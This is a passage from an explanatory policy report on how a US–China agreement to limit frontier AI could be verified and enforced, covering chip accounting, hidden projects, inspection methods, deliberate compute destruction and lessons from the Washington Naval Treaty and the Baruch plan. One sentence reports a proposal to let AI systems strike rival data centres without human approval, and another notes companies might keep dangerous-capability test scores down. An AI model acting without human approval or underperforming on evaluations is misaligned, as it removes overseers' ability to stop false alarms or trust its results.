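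False alarms make compliance less attractive, so deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, and a wrongly accused state gets 44, compliance is worth only 55.7 on average. The chance of detection would then have to be about 68%.

### What inspectors can see

Most proposals start with chips. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the United Nations, explains that chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because they fill large buildings and the compute needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

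AI chips are more useful to count than electricity, which steelworks and towns also use, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that each country declare its large stocks of AI chips and what it uses them for, and that inspectors check that the declarations are true and complete.

The best place to start counting chips is the factory, because so few factories make advanced ones. Satellites can then find most large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements. But these images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Testing a company's public products doesn't reveal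 this either, because the company may have models it has never released.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret buildings. Several data centres can work together on one model, so a search for a single huge site could miss a large project.

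Baker and colleagues divided the inspectors' job into four parts. They have to establish that:

- the chips really did the work their owner declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work;
- nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

A government that wants to cheat will breach whichever of these terms the inspectors are least likely to catch it breaching. If they would catch a breach of the first three 90% of the time and a breach of the fourth 40% of the time, the deal has only about a 40% chance of exposing a careful cheat. Better monitoring inside known data centres would not help until the inspectors got better at finding hidden chips.

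### Which methods work now

Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully developed, could do all four parts of verification by itself, so the others would still work if a government evaded one.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a signed record of their own work | Exist in part, but probably not secure against a state |
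| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Need development |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat and similar signals for comparison with the declared work | Need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments protect and reward staff who report a breach | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable with little preparation |
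| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other | Usable now, without the other side's consent |

Combining the layers could greatly improve the chance of exposing a breach. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance would together have a 66% chance, just above the threshold in the example. But some of the methods could fail together. Interviews and whistleblowing both depend on staff who know about the breach, and a small, loyal team might not reveal it through either.

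Features built into the chips would reveal the most. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log everything the chip does. But a government with something to hide would physically possess the chip, and might control the company that designed it. Chip security has a poor record even against much weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues noted that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Four million of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

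Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate from the AI chips, and both governments could examine their designs. Inspectors could repeat random pieces of a declared training run on other computers to see whether the results matched. Power meters would help show whether the chips had done more work than their owner declared. Baker and colleagues thought a government could probably still get round both the built-in and the attached devices until researchers had made substantial progress.

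Scher and Thiergart estimated roughly how long the methods would take to prepare. Inspectors could start immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Limits on the connections between chips would need only minor changes to existing equipment. One version of a FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it, would take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods would need years of research.

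That estimate dates from November 2024, and in July 2026 Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* still put the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. The two estimates may refer to different devices, but they suggest that the wait will not get much shorter until somebody pays for the work. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

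Governments can also make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who can enter a data centre on any day they choose have less need of a tamper-proof device. The United States and China could therefore begin checking each other fairly soon, but the methods they could use first require the most openness.

### How many chips could stay hidden

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the plan's main text, after a year of declarations and inspections, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Hamamoto (2026), a Japanese consultant, pointed out this difference in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the plan.

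The plan accounts for chips in stages. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 of these, worth about $100 million, declare their purchases first. Within a year, the inspectors account for every company with more than about 2,800. They cannot trace roughly 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images help find half of that 1%. For the rest, both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

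All of this assumes that the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, that most customer records are honest and that auditors can enter the licensed data centres. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the AI Futures Project, quoted the plan's supplement on hidden projects, which also assumes that the United States carries out its policies competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. Under these assumptions, the supplement gives an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

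In one branch of the scenario, however, China's hidden project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The figures look inconsistent because they measure different things. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, which gives these rough comparisons:

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
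| Median estimate of what China could divert | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| Top of the 80% range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Everything outside the 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% figure is therefore close to a cautious limit on what might go missing, and the 500,000 figure describes one project well within that limit. The median of 1.5 million also doesn't account for the chance that the United States would later find some of the chips.

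Alexander wrote that the United States could be confident of finding at least 98.5% of China's chips, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's chips. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, roughly its share of what has been added since 2022, then 1.5 million chips would be 7.5% of its total. The supplement's median would then leave a much larger part of China's AI industry undetected than Alexander's sentence implies.

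Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute and already exceeds the compute of the scenario's hidden project. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that Beijing could declare, but American sales records would not lead inspectors to them. They make up perhaps 3% of the world's current total, so the 98.5% figure looks too optimistic for a deal signed now. It becomes more plausible by 2029, mainly because the scenario has so many more legal chips by then.

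### How fast a hidden project could move

Plan A accepts that some chips would stay hidden, but argues that a project using them would be too slow to matter for a long time. According to Alexander, Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need an estimated ten years or slightly more to reach superintelligence, even though the plan stops AI development only a year or so before superintelligence would have arrived. The project would take longer because it would have much less compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have been doing AI research, which is 200 times what the hidden project would have. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do one year's work, so the ten-year estimate already allows for a lot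 of help from other sources.

Most of that help would come from the research that companies have to publish under Plan A, since a hidden project could read all of it. Plan A therefore calls for the open projects to improve mainly by using more chips, which a hidden project can't copy, while regulators hold back advances in algorithms. If a few important advances got out anyway, the decade could shrink. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about hidden projects and is still very uncertain.

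A small share of the world's compute can also be a large amount. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* calculated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do as much computation as at least 1.5 million human brains, by one estimate of how much a brain does. Nobody knows how to write software that uses the chips that well, but somebody might within ten years.

The longer a project takes, the smaller the yearly chance of detection inspectors need. If the chance is the same each year and independent of other years, 10% a year adds up to 65% over a decade, which is enough when the prize is worth 80. For a project that succeeded in three years, the chance would have to be 29% a year. If the prize were worth 200, as a secret superintelligence might be, it would have to be 22% a year even for the ten-year project. Whistleblowers and spies might achieve that against a project that needed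 half a million chips and the staff to run them, though nobody has evidence from a comparable case.

Starting the deal earlier would also help. The AI Futures Project thinks hidden projects are much more worrying if the two governments wait until AI is already doing most AI research, because China would then begin with a better model. The smuggling figures are a reason to wait until legal chips greatly outnumber untraced ones. But starting earlier is probably safer, since the same stolen or smuggled chips are more dangerous when they can run a stronger model.

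### What an inspection gives away

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they rarely do. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Baker and colleagues cite, attribute this to the need for inspections. A state that reveals enough to prove it isn't cheating may also reveal where it is weak. In many cases no level of inspection is both convincing and safe, so the two sides keep building weapons even though both would prefer a limit.

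In the worked example, an evenly matched state gains only 9 from the deal, because keeping it is worth 57 and racing is worth 48. If the inspections needed to make detection 64% likely would also give away secrets worth more than 9, the state should refuse to sign.

Counting chips in AI data centres passes this test fairly well. The largest sites are visible from space, so a government that declares them reveals little that a rival could not find out. A list of sites could help someone choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

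Checking what the chips are doing is much more dangerous. An inspector could copy the model itself, whereas inspecting a missile only yields information about it. Training code and methods are nearly as valuable as the model. Monitoring equipment could also contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. This kind of checking looks harder for AI than for most weapons.

Unlike a human inspector, a computer can examine a secret and report only whether it passes. Baker and colleagues described how two governments could use a small group of computers in a room to do this. The inspecting side would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the result, while the inspected side would control the room and limit what leaves it, perhaps to the words "pass" or "fail". Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing that is meant to do the same thing without a special room.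 Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But that pilot involved a willing company, and Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could break current versions of confidential computing.

Random sampling reduces how much inspectors have to check. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps collect evidence of what the chips did. The operator commits to its records in advance, so it can't change them after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. Computers with no outside connection examine the sample, and operators then wipe those computers' memory. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, might later replace some of these steps.

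Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of records. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of n records has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of including at least one false record. For 102 records, that chance is 64%, whether the data centre has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. This assumes that inspectors recognise a false record when they see one. Baker and colleagues warned that a cheat might fabricate training results convincing enough to pass if inspectors simply repeated the training, so inspectors would need further tests.

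Slowing the connections between chips reveals even less. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering a customer sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers well but would be almost useless in a large training run, and inspectors could confirm this by examining the cables, without reading any code.

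This seems the most promising way to begin, because it needs little new technology and exposes few secrets. Most data centres that only serve customers could be checked this way. It doesn't work for data centres where companies develop new models, because those centres need fast connections and contain the most valuable secrets. Plan A avoids the conflict between checking and secrecy by making the research public, but a government that wanted to keep its research secret would have to wait for the taps and sealed computers.

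### What checking would miss

Better algorithms are the largest gap in verification. A researcher can have an important idea without using many chips, so counting chips would not reveal it. Ideas also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later. Alexander thinks that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, two governments that don't trust each other will no longer be able to make a deal, because anyone could be hiding one. He expects this to take decades, though limits on algorithms might delay it. Baker and colleagues also doubt that inspectors could prevent such models indefinitely. They think verification should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

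Inspectors would also miss small experiments, partly by design. Baker and colleagues looked only at projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Below that level, inspectors would have to enter many more computer rooms and perhaps examine people's own machines, and the differences they were looking for would be harder to tell from measurement errors. Scher and Thiergart, who worried about small sites working together, thought inspectors might need to monitor even fairly small data centres. That would make a breach harder to hide, but it would also mean inspecting many businesses and universities that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

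Inspectors may examine a model and still underestimate how dangerous it is. They might confirm that it scored below an agreed level on a test of hacking skill, but that result is useful only if the test measures the danger well. Both surveys describe designing such a test as an unsolved problem.

Models that already exist are hard to control because a government could run a few copies for hacking without a large data centre. Baker and colleagues thought that built-in chip features and network taps might eventually track every copy of a closed model, but power meters would probably miss a small operation, and very few people would know about it. None of these methods can recover an open model that people have already downloaded.

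The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described in November would be especially hard to check. A drone can choose a target with a small model on a single chip, so the United States could inspect every data centre in China and still not know whether a person had approved a strike.

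## What keeps a deal in force once it is signed

Inspectors may discover that a government has broken a deal on AI, but no court or police force can make it comply. A deal between the United States and China would last only as long as each preferred keeping it to breaking it. Both would have to keep preferring this even after the technology had changed and the leaders who signed the deal had left office.

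The usual reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce is that the other side will respond if you break it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government that races while its rival holds back gets 5, and mutual restraint gives each of them 3. Each should cheat if they play only once, but if they play every year, each can promise to hold back until the other cheats and to race from then on. Cheating then gives a government 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year, while restraint gives it 3 every year. Restraint is better for any government that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

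Slow detection makes cheating more tempting. If the rival takes three years to notice, the cheat gets a payoff of 5 in each of those years, and restraint is better only if a government values next year's payoff at least 79% as much as this year's.

A government will also care less about future payoffs if it expects the deal to collapse. *Introducing Plan A* cites the end of the New START arms treaty and the short life of the Iran nuclear deal as reasons to finish a deal's work within a decade or two. According to Friedman, Plan A's authors estimate a 48% chance that their deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. If a government otherwise valued next year 90% as much as this one, that risk would lower the figure to 84%, which is still high enough to sustain restraint.

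Breakout is different because the cheat may win before anyone can punish it, and punishment deters a breakout only if it arrives in time. Suppose a breach has some chance of ending the contest for good, after which the cheat gets 5 every year. If that chance were above 50%, even a government that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat.

### Long deals and sudden shifts in power

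A longer deal is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. But they will also be bound by the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose a better term is worth 2 units a year to a government, and the government loses 5 units for each year without a deal. In a two-year deal, the term is worth 4 units in total, which is less than the government would lose from a year's delay. In a twenty-year deal it is worth 40, so the government might reasonably hold out for several years. The AI race would continue while the negotiators waited for each other to give in.

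Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how a rapid shift in power can lead to war between states that would both have preferred a settlement. The state that is about to become weaker would accept a deal if its rival could commit to keep treating it well. But both sides know the rival will want new terms once it is stronger, so the declining state may fight while it still has the advantage.

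The worked example shows why speed matters. The leader has a 70% chance of winning and expects 60.8 from racing now. Suppose its rival can offer concessions worth at most 10 a year, and that after a year the rival will offer only as much as the leader could then get by racing.

| Leader's chance of winning after a year | Value of racing then | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 57.6 | 67.6 |
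| 55% | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| 50% | 48 | 58 |
| 30% | 35.2 | 45.2 |

The leader keeps the deal if it expects its chance of winning to fall to 55%, but starts racing immediately if it expects a fall to 50%. A fall to 30% spread over four years would be manageable, because the leader would lose about 6.4 a year, which is less than the concessions are worth.

AI could shift power much faster than most weapons do. A navy takes decades to build, and rivals can watch it happen. The American lead in AI is only months, and one better training method could double or erase it. If AI systems take over AI research, the balance could change within weeks. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a deal, but cannot give it a reason to stay in the deal after the balance of power has changed.

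### What builds up during a pause

When governments pause the development of better AI, factories may still make chips and researchers may still come up with ideas for improving AI. If the deal later collapses, the race restarts with more chips and ideas than there were before the pause.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this its main objection to Plan A. The fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. Plan A holds back software from about 2030, when the explosion would otherwise begin, but lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 100 times as much again.

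Forethought cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, about three times faster. The table applies both estimates to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Length, at five times faster | Length, at three times faster |
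|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Kokotajlo accepts the basic point, and told 80,000 Hours that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. The figures for 2040 are harder to believe, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available. But even a much longer intelligence explosion would leave little time to respond.

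Suppose the other side needs a week to detect a breach and act. If progress were steady, a government that broke the deal in 2030 would be 2% of the way to superintelligence by the end of that week. On Forethought's figures, one that broke it in 2033 would be almost halfway there, and one that broke it in 2040 would have reached superintelligence in less than a day.

Ideas would accumulate too, because Plan A lets companies study new methods as long as they publish them. The governments then decide which methods are too dangerous to use, and a government that left the deal could use all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to fear that another would go first.

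Forethought says the objection matters most to people who think AI would be fairly safe without a deal. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if a deal holds, as in the worked example, and the deal has a 48% chance of collapsing. If the risk without a deal is 10%, the deal increases the overall risk when the risk after a collapse would be above about 15%. If the risk without a deal is 20%, that threshold is 36%. If it is 50%, the deal is worthwhile even if a collapse would make catastrophe almost certain.

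### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A tries to solve this problem by ensuring that the new chips would be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Kokotajlo described two ways to do it and recommended using both. In the first, new American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. In the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country could seize the other's sites in a crisis, but the owner would probably destroy its chips first.

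Each country would keep chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal. According to Forethought, the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. After the destruction, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. A government that broke the deal would therefore lose the extra chips that made a quick breakout possible, if its rival acted in time.

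Kokotajlo called this a fail-safe and said that Plan A could work without it, though at greater risk. He thinks frightened governments might attack each other's data centres anyway. A Chinese missile strike on data centres near Washington could start a world war, but disabling chips in Mongolia might not.

The host countries would have to agree. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz couldn't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Kokotajlo replied that any willing country would do. He thought Mongolia might agree in return for part ownership and some influence over how AI develops.

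Forethought's greatest worry is that neither state would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the deal. The prospect of retaliation discourages a first nuclear attack, but under this deal it would discourage the state that is supposed to punish a breach. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. If it chose destruction, the United States might still have a copy of its best model somewhere safe, and China would end up with a smaller share of the remaining compute. China would be likely to carry out the threat only if its leaders still thought a fast race would probably end in disaster.

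The destruction would also have to include new chip factories and robots, or the country that cheated could quickly rebuild. Plan A puts these factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy, and by the late 2030s they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied for looser export controls, and expects far greater pressure on a president about to destroy most of the economy.

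Forethought suggests that one way to make a threat to bomb data centres more believable is to let highly reliable AI systems carry it out when they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. But nobody could stop the attack if the alarm was false.

### False alarms and other reasons to use the switch

Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each nuclear power knows the other can detect them. A breach of an AI deal gives no such signal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares detecting one to relying on a panel of quarrelsome experts to agree that somebody has, or might have, launched missiles.

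When breaches are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitoring is fairly accurate. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of attempting a breakout in a given year, and the monitoring system detects 90% of attempts but raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would be real. A government that responded to every alarm would usually be punishing a rival that had done nothing, but if it waited for more evidence, it might respond too late.

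Kokotajlo says that under Plan A companies would publish logs of their research as it happened. Rival companies and foreign governments would be watching, so somebody should notice a dangerous project very quickly. This would be much better than monthly visits from an auditor. But a government planning to break out of the deal would try to falsify the logs first, and experts could still disagree about whether an unusual experiment was dangerous.

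Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres invite pre-emptive attacks. A country with nuclear submarines can wait to check whether an alarm is real, because the submarines would survive a first strike. If the United States thought China was about to disable American data centres, it would have reason to use them for a breakout immediately or to seize China's first.

A government might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, so China could come out ahead by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres. Beijing might fear that an unstable American president would do the same on impulse.

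Kokotajlo said the destruction was designed to be so damaging that nobody would threaten it over a tariff. Mowshowitz reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought a switch that shuts down everyone's new compute was safer than one that lets a few governments cut off their enemies and exempt themselves.

Kokotajlo's reply works for small disputes but is less convincing for large ones. He himself gave a conflict over Taiwan as an example of how the deal might end. In a war that was already wrecking both economies, losing the new data centres would seem to matter much less, and each side might disable the other's to weaken it.

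### Who decides what the deal allows

Any limit on AI will need interpreting, because researchers will keep inventing methods the negotiators didn't foresee. In Plan A's story, the American president and Xi clash over a Chinese method that lets AI keep learning after release, and they threaten each other until Xi gives way. More generally, Plan A predicts that countries will ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

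The critique contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, which has a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't always win. Without one, the critique argues, every disagreement about a training method could turn into a threat to destroy data centres.

Kokotajlo thought the plan would be better than the present situation even without a procedure for settling disputes. He replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and had made the right choice. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself stop governments from signing, and this seems right. At present neither government has given its rival a switch that could cripple its own economy, and each would want to know how disputes would be settled before doing so.

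A procedure for new methods first needs a default for when the two governments disagree. If both must consent to a new method, either can block it, but the number of forbidden methods then grows, and anyone who cheats later can use them. If a method stays legal until both agree to ban it, China could have gone ahead in the story even if the Americans objected.

The governments could instead suspend a disputed method for six months while researchers from both countries tested it. If they still disagreed, a panel from other countries could decide whether the method had passed tests that both governments had accepted in advance. According to the critique, neither power is likely to give outsiders the deciding vote. They might accept a panel that ruled only on test results more readily than one that could rule on anything. But even an established procedure needs continuing support. The WTO's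 appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

Buterin suggested that people who disagree about the danger of AI agree in advance on events that would justify slowing down, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Those who expect no such event lose nothing by agreeing, and those who expect one get a commitment to act. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the commitment, because people have ignored many earlier red lines in AI. The events Buterin listed would come too late to prevent much of the harm. Using an AI system's score on a hacking test as the trigger would give earlier warning, but companies would then have a reason to keep their scores down.

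### Penalties, renewal and ways out

Destroying a country's data centres is far too severe a response to a company that has used slightly more compute for research than the deal allows. If the deal has no smaller penalty, that breach will probably go unpunished. Smaller penalties could include withholding the next shipment of chips, lowering the country's research allowance or closing one data centre for a month.

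To deter a breach, a penalty has to outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. If a breach is worth 2 and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 4. Small penalties are more believable because the punishing side gives up less to impose them, but that also makes them easier to misuse in a quarrel over tariffs, which Kokotajlo wanted to prevent. The governments could reduce the temptation by allowing penalties only after inspectors have confirmed a breach. However, a small penalty, such as a delayed shipment of chips, would not deter a breakout by a state that expects to win the whole contest.

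Short renewable deals help with Fearon's problem because each side has less reason to fight over terms that will last only two years. They also help with Powell's problem because the governments can adjust the terms as the balance of power changes. In the worked example, a leader whose chance of winning had fallen from 70% to 65% could accept a slightly smaller share at the next renewal, and its rival would not have to wait decades for better terms.

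A fixed end date encourages cheating because neither side has future cooperation to lose in the final year. If both expect cheating that year, they also have less reason to comply the year before, and the deal can fail year by year back to the start, as the cash payments do in Stafford and Trager's model. The governments could avoid a known final year by renewing a five-year deal every year, so that it always had at least four years left. If one side refused to renew, the other would have those years to prepare.

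*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can build it safely, so the deal may have to last for decades. It proposes reaching the full agreement in stages. Starting with easier commitments lets each government see whether the other keeps its word before it risks more. But if the balance of power shifts quickly between stages, the side that has gained may no longer want to move to the next one.

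Governments can take bigger risks on steps they can reverse, such as cutting a tariff, than on steps they can't, such as publishing research. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China catch up in algorithms and probably in chip technology. If the deal then collapsed, the United States would face a stronger rival, even after both had destroyed their new data centres. Governments should therefore make irreversible concessions after the other side has kept its promises for some time.

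For similar reasons, Forethought leans towards a deal that first stops the growth of compute and lets software improve slowly, which is the opposite of Plan A. Governments could later allow more chips if that looked safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing chips and factories. Forethought admits that this approach has drawbacks. Better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

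Friedman recommends withdrawal periods and national laws that can survive a change of leader. The deal's limits and inspections would have to continue until the withdrawal period ended. Otherwise, the departing state could expel the inspectors and start training on the day it gave notice. A government planning to break the deal in secret would give no notice, so a withdrawal period would mainly help when a new U.S. president or Chinese leader disliked the terms and wanted to renegotiate them.

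## What superpower arms control shows

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a withdrawal period of the kind Friedman recommends for AI. A country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice and keep to the limits in the meantime. This gave countries time to prepare for an arms race but did not prevent one. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the last day of 1936. Japanese engineers used those two years to design the largest battleships ever built, and shipyards began work on them in 1937. The United States had started preparing before Japan gave notice, when Congress approved more than a hundred new warships.

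Several other deals of the past century ran into problems that an AI deal would also face. But weapons differ from AI in important ways, so each comparison needs checking.

### Fixed ratios for battleships

The treaty limited capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that weighed more than 10,000 tons or had guns wider than 8 inches. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the total tonnage each country could keep replacing:

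| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The United States had the world's strongest economy and could have outbuilt all of them. President Warren Harding wanted to, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah won an overwhelming vote for a resolution calling on Harding to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan. Harding then had his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, open the conference with a drastic offer that named the ships each navy should scrap. If the others refused, Harding could blame them and ask Congress for the money again.

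They accepted, largely because they were short of money too. Britain's economy had shrunk by 9.7% in 1921, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, settled for 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. Hughes agreed to this readily because he thought Congress would never pay to fortify Guam and the Philippines. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, American code-breakers had also read Japanese cables confirming what Japan would accept.

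The concession on bases may have been worth more to Japan than the extra ships. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), a critic writing two months after the signing called the quarrel over the ratio a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

An American president might likewise trade away AI projects that he could not complete. If data centres are going to run short of electricity, promising not to build some of them gives up less than it appears to. But Chinese officials can read the same forecasts and would discount the offer. The main motive for Harding's 1922 treaty, saving public money, is also missing, because private companies pay for most American AI. They expect to profit from it, so a limit would reduce the government's tax revenue.

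The treaty worked well for the ships it covered. Governments scrapped battleships on schedule, and they could do without inspectors because a battleship takes years to build in a dockyard that people can see. Navies then competed by building cruisers just within the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit these cruisers. A 1930 treaty signed in London did, but it left Japan with little more than 60% of the American strength in heavy cruisers.

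Many Japanese admirals resented the lower ratio from the start. Six weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi won approval for the London treaty, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. The treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of influential navy posts. Japan demanded equality in 1935, and its delegates walked out of another London conference on 15 January 1936 when they could not get it.

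China might feel the same way about a permanent ratio for compute, particularly if it expected to catch up. The gap is also much wider than the naval one. China has about 14% as much compute as the United States, according to Epoch AI's figures for compute added since 2022. If China's allowed share rose on an agreed schedule, its leaders would have a concession to show their own hardliners, but the United States would be agreeing to give up its lead.

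The 1922 treaty required a conference after eight years to consider new technology. Chatbots went from not existing in their present form to being in use between 2018 and 2026, so an AI deal would need reviews far more often.

### An offer from the only country with the bomb

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. The offer began as a report by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

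President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. The original relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch changed it to call for swift punishment that no Security Council veto could block. He presented the choice as one "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a rival plan five days later.

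| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| When the United States disarms | At the end | At the start |
| Punishment for cheating | Swift, possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Security Council veto | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations written with AI in mind, calls the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then stopped, keeping their bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its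 uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, which probably mattered less. If a country had broken the agreement, the others could have gone to war whether or not the Security Council approved. But Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat the plan.

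A better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think that any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

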